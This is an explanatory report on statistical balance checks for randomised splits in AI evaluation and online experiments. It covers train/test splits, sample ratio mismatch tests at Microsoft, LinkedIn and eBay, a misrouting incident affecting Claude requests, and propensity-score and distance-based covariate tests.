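# Checking whether AI evaluation traffic and test-set splits are random

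## What a random split guarantees and what a balance check tests

Developers who evaluate an AI system usually start by dividing users or data into groups. They send some users to one version of a chatbot and the rest to another, or they train a model on part of a collection of questions and test it on the remainder. If the division is random, the groups differ in make-up only by chance, and statistical methods can bound the effects of chance. But if something else determines who or what goes into each group, such as a calendar date or a faulty server, the groups may differ in ways that look like a difference between models. A balance check is a statistical test for signs of a non-random division. It compares recorded properties of the groups with what a random division would typically produce.

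### One set of questions, split twice

Suppose a company has 400 questions that customers typed to its support chatbot, 100 from each month from January to April. The company opened a German shop in March, so the number of questions in German rose from 10 a month in January and February to 40 a month in March and April. The company wants to train a model on 200 of the 400 questions and test it on the other 200, which are called the held-out set, or test set. It uses the model's score on the test set to estimate how the model would score on new questions.

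Each of the 400 questions is a unit, the thing assigned to a group. The split is the assignment of every unit to either training or test. Language, month and length are covariates, meaning properties that each unit had before the split.

The company could have a computer shuffle the questions and send the first 200 to training and the other 200 to the test. It could also get two groups of 200 by splitting the questions by date, with January and February for training and March and April for the test. Under the date split, German questions make up 10% of the training group and 40% of the test group, so a poor test score might mean that the model handles new questions badly in general, or only that it has seen little German.

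Splitting by date is often deliberate, because a deployed system will face future questions. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark built from published cell-biology experiments, trains on experiments published before 2021 and tests on those published after 2021 to include a realistic shift. But splitting by date can also make the training and test sets differ in other covariates. The dataset in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) held only clinical trials that had ended, so it included trials with a late start date only if they were short, and short trials enrol fewer patients. A split by start date therefore filled the test set with short, small trials. Splitting by completion date instead reduced the distortion.

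The effect on scores of choosing a random split over a split by date varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares the two methods for three models that predict clicks, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked case above a random unclicked one (0.5 is guessing). At one starting date, the random split gave AUCs about 0.014 higher than the date split. At another, the gap was under 0.001 for all three models. After reviewing 257 papers on the evaluation of language technology, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, list over-optimistic scores among the known problems of random splits and conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A random split is therefore not always the right choice, but the checks in this report concern whether a split presented as random really was.

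### What the shuffle guarantees

A proper shuffle makes every possible group of 200 questions equally likely, so nothing about a question affects which group it lands in. As Greenland and Robins (2009) explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, random assignment is independent of every event that precedes it. Group membership is therefore independent of the language and month that the company recorded, of unrecorded facts such as the customer's mood, and of how well any already finished model would answer the question.

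That last independence is the useful one. Let $s_i$ be the score that a finished model would get on question $i$, and let the test group $T$ be a random $n$ of the $N$ questions. Each question has the same chance, $n/N$, of being in $T$, so the average test score, taken over all possible shuffles, is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T} s_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}\,s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,$$

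which is the model's score on the whole collection. The same reasoning covers a comparison of two chatbots on randomly divided users: averaged over all possible assignments, the difference between the groups equals the true average effect of swapping one chatbot for the other. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, this needs no regression model, no bell curve and no large sample. The shuffle is the only source of chance in the argument.

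The guarantee holds only if the shuffle happened, and the data cannot prove that it did. To confirm directly that assignment was independent of outcomes, an analyst would have to know how each user would have fared with both chatbots, but each user used only one. *The Power of Prognosis* (2022) explains that in experiments generally, independence follows from the physical process of randomisation, and nobody can verify it directly from the results. A balance check therefore cannot replace the code that did the shuffling as evidence.

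### Random describes a procedure, balanced describes a result

A random split guarantees that the groups match on average over all shuffles, but the company shuffles only once. Its 400 questions include 100 in German, so a random test group contains 50 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. Roughly 95 shuffles in 100 put between 42 and 58 German questions in the test group. A test group with 57 is somewhat uneven but consistent with a random split. The date split put 80 German questions in the test group, which a shuffle would do less than once in a billion attempts.

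Random splits are much less reliable at balancing small groups. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, discusses an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a treatment. Even though the toss is fair, every difference between the patients becomes a difference between the groups. Saint-Mont then calculates how quickly imbalance shrinks as groups grow. With 50 units per group and a trait that half the population has, the groups differ by more than 20 percentage points in about 4% of random splits. With ten such independent traits, at least one differs by that much in about 30% of splits. The standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$ for a trait with frequency $p$ and groups of size $n$, so for $p = 0.5$ it falls from 10 percentage points with 50 units per group to 1 point with 5,000.

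Saint-Mont concludes that experimenters should construct comparable groups on purpose and rely less on chance. Greenland and Robins accept the premise, writing that randomisation refers "only to the *mechanism*" and not to its product. But they add that the margin of error around a randomised result already allows for the unevenness left by chance, which shrinks as the groups grow. That answer seems sufficient for an evaluation with thousands of units. Saint-Mont's worry is serious for a 50-item benchmark, but addressing it does not require giving up the shuffle. The company could shuffle its German and English questions separately, so that each group gets exactly 50 in German and chance decides everything else. It could also reshuffle until the groups look even enough. *Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) analyses this method. Either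 way, a later balance check on the same covariates passes by construction, so a pass is no longer evidence about the shuffle.

### Testing a coin, testing a split

A balance check tests whether a split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance, much as one might test whether a coin is fair. Suppose a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the coin is fair and the tosses do not affect each other. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the expected 10 heads as the one observed. Here that means 14 or more heads, or 6 or fewer, which gives a p-value of 0.115. With 15 heads, the p-value would have been 0.041.

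By convention, many testers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would call this coin unfair at 15 heads but not at 14. The false-positive rate is how often such a rule calls a fair coin unfair. The cut-off limits this rate to at most 5%, and here it is 4.1% because the number of heads must be a whole number. Power is how often the rule detects a coin that really is unfair, and it depends on how unfair the coin is and how many tosses there are. If the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, the rule detects it 42% of the time with 20 tosses and about 98% of the time with 100.

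The null hypothesis of a balance check is that a random procedure made the split. The company might compare the number of German questions in its groups. If 57 of the 100 are in the test group, the p-value is about 0.13, while the date split gives a p-value below a billionth. Checking more covariates raises the chance of a false alarm. *Pairwise Sequential Randomization and Its Properties* (2016) gives the example of ten independent covariates, each with a 5% false-positive rate: even under a flawless shuffle, the chance that at least one looks unbalanced is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Reviewers of medical trials mistake chance imbalance for bias often enough that *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* warns them about it. One team had marked a trial as high-risk because age and two other characteristics differed with p-values under 0.1, though chance often produces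 that much imbalance.

Power matters just as much, because a check with little power passes nearly every split, random or not. In *Does your AB have controlled randomization?*, Wong (2026) calculates how many users a website experiment needs if it checks 20 covariates together. When those covariates explain one ten-thousandth of the variation in group assignment, the experiment needs 209,603 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance.

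Many people misread a p-value as the probability that the split was random. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort even among people with advanced statistical training. A large p-value also doesn't show that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it means the data are unsurprising under that hypothesis, and that the same data may be just as unsurprising under many others. For example, fourteen heads in twenty tosses was not enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair, but it is also the average result for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

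### Three conditions for trusting a comparison

A comparison can mislead even if the split was random, because it depends on three separate conditions: no confounding, no interference and no exposure.

Confounding is a difference in outcomes between groups that arises because the groups contain different units. If one chatbot happens to serve more experienced users, who would be happier with any chatbot, its ratings will be higher even if it is no better. Wong separates the raw difference between two groups into an average effect and a baseline gap, which is the difference that would exist if both groups had received the same thing. Confounding is this baseline gap. Wong also shows that unequal group sizes do not cause confounding, so a 60/40 split of users does not bias the comparison if both groups have the same mix of people.

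Interference occurs when one unit's outcome depends on how other units were assigned. Experimenters usually assume there is none. *A randomization-based theory for preliminary testing of covariate balance in controlled trials* (2023) states this assumption and credits it to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1980. The assumption can fail when two chatbots share servers. If one is slow and ties up the servers, users of the faster one also wait longer, so the comparison understates how much better the faster one would be on its own.

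Exposure, also called contamination, means that a model trained on a test item or a close copy of it. Suppose 40 of the company's 400 questions had appeared with answers on a public help forum included in the model's training data. A shuffle sends about 20 of them to each group, so every covariate balances but the test score is still too high. *AssayBench* adds a separate set of 19 experiments published after September 2025 because language models have probably trained on much of the older literature. Developers often do not disclose their training data, and Dhar and colleagues note that this makes it hard for outsiders to establish exposure.

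A balance check can detect only confounding that shows up in recorded covariates. If the company never recorded how experienced its users were, it cannot check whether experience is balanced. Checking recorded covariates one at a time can also miss an imbalance in their combinations. In an example of Saint-Mont's, one group consists of an old man and a young woman, and the other of an old woman and a young man. Age and sex are each balanced, but the only young woman is in the first group. A balance check also cannot detect the interference and exposure problems from the shared servers and the help forum, because these don't change the make-up of the two groups.

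### Where AI evaluation uses splits

Splits occur in three places in AI evaluation. One is live traffic, where users or their requests are split among the arms of an experiment, each served by a different model. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance run tens of thousands of online experiments a day. At that scale, the checks have to be automatic. The simplest checks count the users in each arm, and more demanding ones use each user's covariates to estimate the probability that the user is in a given arm.

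Training and test sets are another place, with documents, recordings or questions as the units. The last, less familiar place is research on detecting whether a given document was in a model's training corpus. Researchers need documents whose status they already know, and the detection method has to tell those inside the corpus from those outside it. If the outside documents are newer, the groups are split by date, as in the company's case, and a method can succeed by recognising recent topics without detecting anything about the model's training.

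### Why covariates must come before the split

In all of these settings, a balance check may use only covariates that were fixed before the split. Random assignment is independent of those covariates, but it can affect anything measured later. For example, if one chatbot gives longer answers, its users may send fewer follow-up messages. A check on messages per user will then report an imbalance caused by the chatbot, even if users were assigned at random.

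Selecting or adjusting on later information can be worse, because it can undo the randomisation. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a trial of whether a civics class makes students more likely to vote. An analyst compares only students who report little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class and are still uninterested are the hardest to engage, and disproportionately poor. The uninterested students who did not take it include many whom the class would have interested in politics. The comparison could therefore suggest that the class lowers turnout even though it does not. Montgomery and colleagues found that, of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on something measured after treatment. The equivalent in a chatbot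 experiment is to keep only the conversations that users rated.

*Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) observes that many covariates recorded during an experiment are unaffected by the treatment and stay balanced, and uses them to make results more precise. But if an analyst finds one of them out of balance, the balance check cannot show whether the assignment failed or the treatment changed the covariate after all.

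The rule is easier to break unnoticed with training and test sets, because the split changes the model but not the documents. A model usually makes smaller errors on items it trained on, so its errors will differ between the two groups even if the split was random. A check on whether the split was random therefore has to use only the items, not the trained model.

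## Microsoft and LinkedIn: counting how many users each group received

The simplest balance check on live traffic ignores covariates and only counts users. Companies with large websites apply it to A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign each user to the current version of a product (the control) or to a changed version (the treatment). The experimenters decide beforehand what share of users each group should receive, usually half. If the counts differ from the plan by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that the company's experimentation platform withholds the results of every A/B test until the test passes this check.

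### From counts to a p-value

The usual method is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test. Let $O_i$ be the number of users observed in arm $i$, and let $E_i$ be the number expected, which is the total number of users times the planned share for that arm. The test statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Squaring stops a surplus in one arm from cancelling a shortfall in another, and dividing by $E_i$ accounts for the larger chance differences in larger arms. The null hypothesis is that the system assigned each user independently, with the planned probabilities. If so, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are arms. With two arms, $X^2$ would average 1 and exceed 3.84 in about 5% of experiments.

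Suppose a test with a planned 50/50 split ends with 600 users in one arm and 400 in the other. Each arm should have about 500, so $X^2 = 100^2/500 + 100^2/500 = 40$. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on the website of the experimentation specialist Lukas Vermeer, gives the p-value as about 2.5 in ten billion. A split of 502 to 498 gives $X^2 = 0.016$ and a p-value of 0.90.

Suppose that the arms have 44,000 and 45,000 users. The expected count is 44,500, so $X^2 = 2 \times 500^2/44{,}500 = 11.24$ and the p-value is about 0.0008. The shares, 49.4% and 50.6%, look harmless, and they would be with only 440 and 450 users, where the statistic falls to 0.11 and the p-value rises to 0.74. For an even split between arms of size $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to $(a-b)^2/(a+b)$. A hundred times as many users in the same proportions therefore gives a statistic a hundred times as large, so a split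 can't be judged by its ratio alone. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, which draws on their work at eBay, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that a ratio of two to three is unremarkable with 2 and 3 users but alarming with 2,000 and 3,000.

The planned split need not be even. If a company plans to send 80% of 1,000 users to the control group but finds 500 in each group, the even result indicates a fault, because the expected counts are 800 and 200 and the chi-squared statistic is 562.5.

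Companies use different p-value thresholds for raising an alarm. Microsoft uses 0.0005, while a browser extension that Vermeer's site used to offer flagged anything below 0.01. The split of 44,000 to 45,000 would have triggered the extension's alarm but not Microsoft's.

### How often the counts are wrong

An analysis of one year of Microsoft's A/B tests found a sample ratio mismatch in about 6% of them. LinkedIn found a mismatch in about 10% of its triggered experiments, which analyse only users who met some condition, such as visiting the page that changed. The triggering condition adds another step at which users can drop out, so LinkedIn's higher figure does not mean that it assigned users less carefully.

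Chance explains few of these mismatches. A flawless system would produce a p-value below Microsoft's threshold in one of every 2,000 experiments, and a threshold of 0.01 would flag only 1%. At Microsoft's rate, a product with ten thousand experiments a year would have more than one mismatch a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* says that both companies had spent several years removing the causes, so the figures describe experienced teams. It also says that no other company is known to have published such figures.

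### Where users go missing

A mismatch can arise even after users are correctly randomized, because the final count includes only users who were assigned, received their version, left a record and passed the analyst's filters. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019) draws on more than 25 products at four companies and classifies the causes by the stage at which they occur. Vermeer, a co-author, keeps an expanded version of the classification online as *Taxonomy Of Causes*.

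Some faults occur when users are assigned to groups. One company's assignment service sorted users into 1,000 buckets with a hash function, which turns a user ID into a number that looks random. A bug gave the control one bucket too few, so a planned 50/50 test ran as 49.9/50. A deviation this small is hard to detect, because the statistic takes about 12 million users to reach Microsoft's threshold on average. The bug also did little harm. The hash function determined which users were left out, so the remaining users were still a random sample and the experiment lost only a little precision.

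Faults during execution are usually worse, because whether a user is counted then depends on what happened to them during the test. In 2021 an eBay team tested a rewritten service by redirecting the treatment group from the old service to the new one. The system had assigned equal numbers of users to each group, but some redirects failed or arrived late, so the data included fewer treatment users. A user with a poor connection would be more likely to be missing from the treatment group than from the control group.

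Log processing caused the best-known case. A team at MSN, Microsoft's web portal, increased the number of rotating cards at the top of the home page from 12 to 16, expecting people to click more. The results instead showed a fall in engagement, along with a warning that the treatment had too few users. Some people had clicked so much on the longer display that a bot-detection algorithm classed them as automated traffic and removed them. After engineers adjusted the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the results showed a rise in engagement.

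At the analysis stage, the usual cause of a mismatch is the triggering condition. Suppose a shop adds a field for coupon codes to its checkout page, and an analyst keeps only users who saw the field. Nobody in the control group saw it, so the analysis drops them all unless the software recorded when they would have seen it. Microsoft recommends a condition that users in either group can meet before the change affects them, such as visiting the checkout page.

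Investigators cannot tell from the overall count which of these faults occurred, so they repeat the count on parts of the data. If the split matches the plan for all assigned users but not for triggered users, they suspect the trigger condition. If one browser or country accounts for the gap, they look there. At eBay, Nie and colleagues traced one mismatch to a single country, where the arms differed by about 11% while most other countries showed no gap. The new version had slowed that country's site, so bots clicked more slowly and the filter stopped excluding them from the treatment group. The fault was therefore in the arm with too many users, whereas at MSN it was in the arm with too few.

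### How a small loss reverses a result

The MSN result reversed because the missing users were the ones who had responded most. *Frequently Asked Questions* describes another test, which recorded 9,463 users in the control and 7,681 in the treatment. In the control, 235 users (2.48%) converted, meaning that they did what the site wanted, such as buying something. In the treatment, 193 did (2.51%), a slightly higher rate. But the treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, and many users had probably left before the tracking software recorded them. If the treatment also received 9,463 users and none of the missing 1,782 converted, its conversion rate was 2.04%, 18% lower than the control's.

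The opposite assumption, that every missing user converted, gives a rate of 20.9%. These two figures are called extreme value bounds, and the true effect could be anything from a clear loss to an eightfold gain. The upper bound is absurd for a slow page, but ruling it out requires knowing why the users disappeared, and we can't tell that from the counts.

That test lost almost a fifth of one group, but a loss of 1% can be enough to reverse a result. Suppose each arm has 100,000 users, with a true conversion rate of 10% in the control and 10.4% in the treatment. With complete data, the treatment would look better, with a p-value of about 0.003. If a bot filter removes 1,000 treatment users, all of whom had converted, the analyst sees 9,400 conversions among 99,000 users, a rate of 9.5%, and concludes that the treatment is worse, with a p-value of about 0.00015. Comparing the counts of 100,000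 and 99,000 gives a p-value of 0.025, which passes at Microsoft's threshold.

This happens because losing only converters moves the conversion rate further, relative to its normal variation, than it moves the count. At a conversion rate near 10%, it moves about three times as far. With a million users per arm, the count test would easily detect the same 1% loss, with a statistic of about 50. At some smaller sizes, the outcome is already wrong by a statistically significant amount while the counts still look acceptable.

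### Checking every day

The chi-square test's false-positive rate holds only for a single test at a sample size fixed in advance, so running the test daily to catch a broken experiment early raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests and a 5% threshold, a flawless experiment has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That is below the 40% for ten independent tests, because each day's total includes all the earlier users, but the chance keeps growing with more tests. An experimenter who never stopped testing would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

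Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a test that remains valid however often anyone looks. It compares two explanations of the counts. One is that users follow the planned shares. The other is that they follow some unknown shares, with a prior distribution that describes how plausible each possibility was before the data came in. The test tracks the odds $O_n$ of the second explanation against the first after $n$ users. For two arms with a planned even split, and a prior that treats all shares as equally plausible, the formula is

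$$O_n = \frac{2^n\, a!\, b!}{(n+1)!},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the counts so far and $n = a + b$.

The odds start at 1. If the planned split is correct, the expected value of the odds after the next user always equals their current value. Sequences with this property are called martingales, and a mathematical result about them implies that the chance of the odds ever reaching $1/u$ is at most $u$. So if an experimenter raises an alarm when the odds reach 20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole experiment is at most 5%, even if she checks after every user. If the split is wrong, the odds grow without limit and eventually trigger the alarm. In one simulation by Lindon and Malek, users were meant to be split 10/40/50 among three arms, but the true shares were 10/30/60. The test rejected the planned split at the 5% level after 144 users.

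This protection makes the test less sensitive. For 600 against 400 users, the odds are about 21 million, still far more than an alarm needs. For 44,000 against 45,000, they are only about 1.2, although a single chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.0008. The odds are this low because the flat prior gives too much weight to very uneven splits, which hardly ever occur. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the prior around the planned shares when the likely faults are small. A prior with the weight of 10,000 imaginary users split evenly raises the odds in the second example to about 50, enough for an alarm. The experimenter has to choose the prior before seeing the counts.

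Optimizely, which sells experimentation software, uses a sequential test of this kind and checks the counts daily. It also advises against waiting until the end because later traffic can even out the totals and hide a fault that occurred midway through the experiment.

eBay uses an older sequential method, the sequential probability ratio test, and builds in a tolerance. For an even split, the test weighs the planned 50% against a share one percentage point away. Nie and colleagues compared it with a daily chi-square test on 519 long-running experiments, counting a mismatch as real if the arms differed by more than 1%. The chi-square test, with a 1% threshold, raised 719 false alarms in about 14,500 daily checks. The sequential test raised 16, and it caught almost as many of the real mismatches, 282 against 285. Both missed more than half of them.

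Most of that improvement probably came from the tolerance. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of at least one false alarm during an experiment, but not the rate on any given day, which should have stayed near 1%. The chi-square test flagged about 5% of the days without a "real" mismatch, so it must have been detecting deviations smaller than 1%. Nie and colleagues say that deviations of 0.1% are common at eBay and no cause for concern, and ignoring them avoids much pointless investigation. But the formula for eBay's test implies that a deviation of less than about half a percentage point in an arm's share will tend to lower the statistic as users accumulate. The loss of 1,000 converters described above changes the treatment's share by only a quarter of a point, so eBay's test would be unlikely to flag it even with millions of users.

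### Claude requests on the wrong servers

AI laboratories also divide traffic, both among experimental arms and among servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, says that a bug degraded some responses from Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, from 5 August to 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company was preparing servers for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and its routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers.

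At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company balanced load among its servers increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted this way. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and the mixture of symptoms made the cause hard to find. Anthropic writes that its own evaluations did not detect the degradation, and that it did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change.

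Counts could also have tested whether Anthropic's routing followed its plan, although Anthropic was not comparing two arms. Short requests were supposed to go to one type of server and long requests to the other. A request's length is a covariate fixed before routing, so engineers could tabulate requests by length and server type. Two of the table's four cells should be empty. Even one short request on a long-context server departs from the plan, so no chi-square test is necessary (its formula would divide by an expected count of zero).

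The total number of requests on each type of server would have been a weaker signal. Nobody fixes in advance how many long requests customers will send, so a shift of 0.8% could be mistaken for a change in demand. The counts would also have to be hourly, because a monthly average dilutes an hour when the error rate reached 16%. They would have to be separate for each platform too, because the error rate was far lower where customers reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

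Counting the users in each group would not have detected the routing error. If Anthropic had been comparing Sonnet 4 with another model on two equal groups of users, the error would have changed what some Sonnet 4 users received without moving anyone between groups, so the counts would have matched the plan. The comparison would still have understated how well Sonnet 4 performed on the right servers.

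The errors were also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. This violates the chi-square test's assumption that units are independent. For example, suppose 1,000 users each send 20 requests, and all of a user's requests go to the same arm. A fair shuffle might put 520 users in one arm and 480 in the other, which gives a statistic of 1.6 and a p-value of 0.21. If an analyst counts requests instead, the arms have 10,400 and 9,600, the statistic is 32, and the p-value is below one in ten million, even though the assignment was fair. The p-value is far too small because the test assumes 20,000 independent assignments when there were only 1,000.

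If user $i$ sends $m_i$ requests and they all go to one arm, counting requests inflates the statistic by an average factor of $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$. A few very heavy users can make this factor much larger than the average number of requests per user. Counting the units that the system assigns independently, such as users or whole conversations, avoids this inflation.

Stickiness also affects how to read Anthropic's two percentages. One counts all Sonnet 4 requests and the other counts only Claude Code users, so they cover different populations. Even within one population, a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of misrouted messages on fewer people, who then have a much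 worse experience than the overall share suggests. A study of how much the bug harmed users would therefore need to analyse users or conversations, because repeated bad responses to the same person are not independent evidence.

### Equal counts, different users

Counting requests per server cannot expose faults that occur even when every request goes to the right server. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and the third was an instruction to write more briefly. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

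Counting users in smaller groups can reveal some faults that the totals for each arm miss. eBay sorts its users into 100 buckets before it forms the arms of an experiment, and it monitors the number of users in every bucket. In one experiment in 2021, buckets 0 to 9 formed the control and buckets 10 to 19 the treatment, but about 0.3% of the users recorded in the two arms belonged to other buckets because a tracking application had logged the wrong user IDs. Such an error could affect both arms equally and leave the ratio between them unchanged, but the bucket counts were visibly uneven.

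Opposite errors can also cancel in the total count. A slow page might lose 1,000 mobile users from the treatment while extra logging on desktop computers picks up 1,000 users whom the control fails to record. Microsoft's investigators would see this if they counted each kind of device separately, but they normally start such an investigation only after the total count fails the check. Optimizely does not check segments, arguing that whatever raises the chance of a bad outcome in every segment also raises it overall. That is true when the errors all go in the same direction, but errors in opposite directions can cancel.

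A count check can also miss a non-random split when no data is missing. The company in the support-chatbot example split its 400 questions by date and got exactly 200 in each group. The chi-square statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1, the best result a count check can give, even though one group has 20 German questions and the other has 80. Detecting that difference requires a test on covariates such as language.

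## Adobe: three tests of whether website visitors were split at random

Websites record many covariates for each visitor, such as browser and age, and a faulty split may make the groups differ in one covariate, several, or only certain combinations. Miao, Yuan and Yan (2018), in *Equivalence Test in Multi-dimensional Space*, tried three tests on simulated visitors and on data from Adobe, the software company where Yuan and Yan worked. The data form a table with a row for each visitor and a column for each covariate, and all the covariates are categorical, with age, for example, recorded in bands. The null hypothesis is that all groups have the same joint distribution, so each combination of values is equally likely in every group.

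### One column at a time

The usual check, which Miao and colleagues use as their baseline, is to run an F-test on each column, comparing the differences between the groups' averages with the variation inside the groups. If no column has a p-value below 0.05, the analyst accepts the split as random.

Groups with different mixes of people can have the same average. Suppose a column codes students as 0, employed people as 1 and unemployed people as 2. A group of half students and half unemployed people has an average of 1, and so does a group of only employed people. A chi-square test on the categories avoids this problem. It uses the same sum as the count check but takes the expected counts from the table. If a quarter of all visitors are students, about a quarter of each group should be students.

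The baseline also ignores combinations of columns, such as age and sex together in Saint-Mont's example.

Finally, the baseline doesn't correct for the number of tests. Adobe's data had 383 columns. If they were independent, a properly random split would produce about 19 p-values below 0.05 on average, and its chance of passing would be about three in a billion.

### Predicting the group from the covariates

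The propensity score is the probability that a unit is in a given group, given its covariates. Statisticians also use these scores to reweight groups that differ, but here they serve only to test the split. If the split was random, the covariates contain no information about the group, and nobody can predict a visitor's group from them better than by guessing. The propensity-score test goes as follows:

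1. Pool the groups and set aside some rows from each.
2. Fit a classifier to the remaining rows that predicts the group from the covariates. Miao and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the covariates into a probability.
3. Predict the group of each held-out row.
4. Tabulate predicted groups against actual groups, and compute the chi-square p-value for the table.
5. Shuffle the group labels among the rows and repeat steps 2 to 4, many times over. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value from the real labels is below the 5th percentile of those from the shuffled labels.

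The support-chatbot company's split by date put 20 German questions in the training group and 80 in the test group. A classifier whose only input is the language will predict "test" for German questions and "training" for English ones. If the company fits it on 320 of the 400 questions and holds out 80 in the same proportions, the classifier predicts "test" for 20 of the held-out questions, 16 of them correctly, and "training" for the other 60, 36 of them correctly. Under a random split, the expected numbers of correct predictions would be 10 and 30. The chi-square statistic is 9.6, and the p-value is about 0.002.

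The same proportions in all 400 questions would give a statistic of 48, so holding out rows greatly reduces the test's power. But if a classifier is tested on the rows it learned from, it can appear to predict the group even after a perfect shuffle, because with many covariates it can overfit to accidental patterns in those rows.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2019), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, show that overfitting can badly distort a standard test. They used records of 1,003 people charged with drug felonies, whom a court had divided among nine judges' calendars, supposedly at random. They fitted a logistic regression with all pairwise combinations of the covariates, which had 169 coefficients. The usual likelihood ratio test gave a p-value of 0.001 for assignment to the first calendar, which would suggest that assignment was not random. But when they shuffled the assignments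 1,000 times, the same test rejected random assignment at the 5% level in 74% to 85% of shuffles, depending on the calendar.

A permutation test accounts for this overfitting by shuffling the labels many times and refitting the classifier each time. The classifier overfits the shuffled labels too, so the test compares the original result with others that are also overfitted. For the first calendar, the test gave a p-value of 0.25.

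### How many shuffles

A permutation test can also report a p-value directly. If $w$ shuffles include $b$ that look at least as unbalanced as the real split, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}.$$

The extra 1 counts the real split, which is one of the arrangements a shuffle could have produced. If the null hypothesis is true, the real split is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $w+1$ arrangements, barring ties. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. Many software packages compute $b/w$ instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that most published permutation p-values are too small by about $1/w$ for this reason.

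The error hardly matters at a threshold of 0.05, but it does at the strict thresholds companies use for automatic alarms. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To reach the 0.0005 that Microsoft requires for its count check, an analyst needs at least 1,999 shuffles and must refit the classifier for each one.

### Comparing distances between visitors

The second test compares distances between visitors and needs no classifier. If two groups have the same make-up, a visitor should be about as far from visitors in the other group as from visitors in their own. In *DISCO analysis*, Rizzo and Székely (2010) turned this idea into a test called DISCO, short for "distance components".

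Let $g_{jk}$ be the average of $\lVert a-b\rVert^{\alpha}$ over all pairs with $a$ in group $j$ and $b$ in group $k$, where $\lVert a-b\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two rows and the analyst chooses the exponent $\alpha$. For two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ rows, $N$ in total, the dispersion between the groups is

$$S_\alpha = \frac{n_1 n_2}{2N}\,\bigl(2g_{12} - g_{11} - g_{22}\bigr),$$

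and the dispersion within them is $W_\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 g_{11} + n_2 g_{22})$. With more than two groups, $S_\alpha$ adds up the same expression over every pair of groups, and $W_\alpha$ has a term for each group. The test statistic for $K$ groups is

$$F_\alpha = \frac{S_\alpha/(K-1)}{W_\alpha/(N-K)}.$$

(Miao and colleagues misprint $N-K$ in this formula.) Under a random split, the numerator and denominator estimate the same quantity, so the ratio should be near 1. We again set the threshold by permuting the labels, which is faster here than with a classifier because the distances between rows stay the same when the labels are shuffled.

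The exponent determines which differences the test can detect. Suppose one group has two visitors with 0 and 2 earlier visits, and the other has two visitors with 1 each. The groups have the same average but different spreads. With $\alpha = 1$, the bracket in $S_\alpha$ is $2 \times 1 - 1 - 0 = 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, it is $2 \times 1 - 2 - 0 = 0$, because with squared distances the bracket depends only on the difference between the averages. Rizzo and Székely prove that, for data with finite variance, a test with any exponent strictly between 0 and 2 will detect every kind of difference if the groups are large enough.

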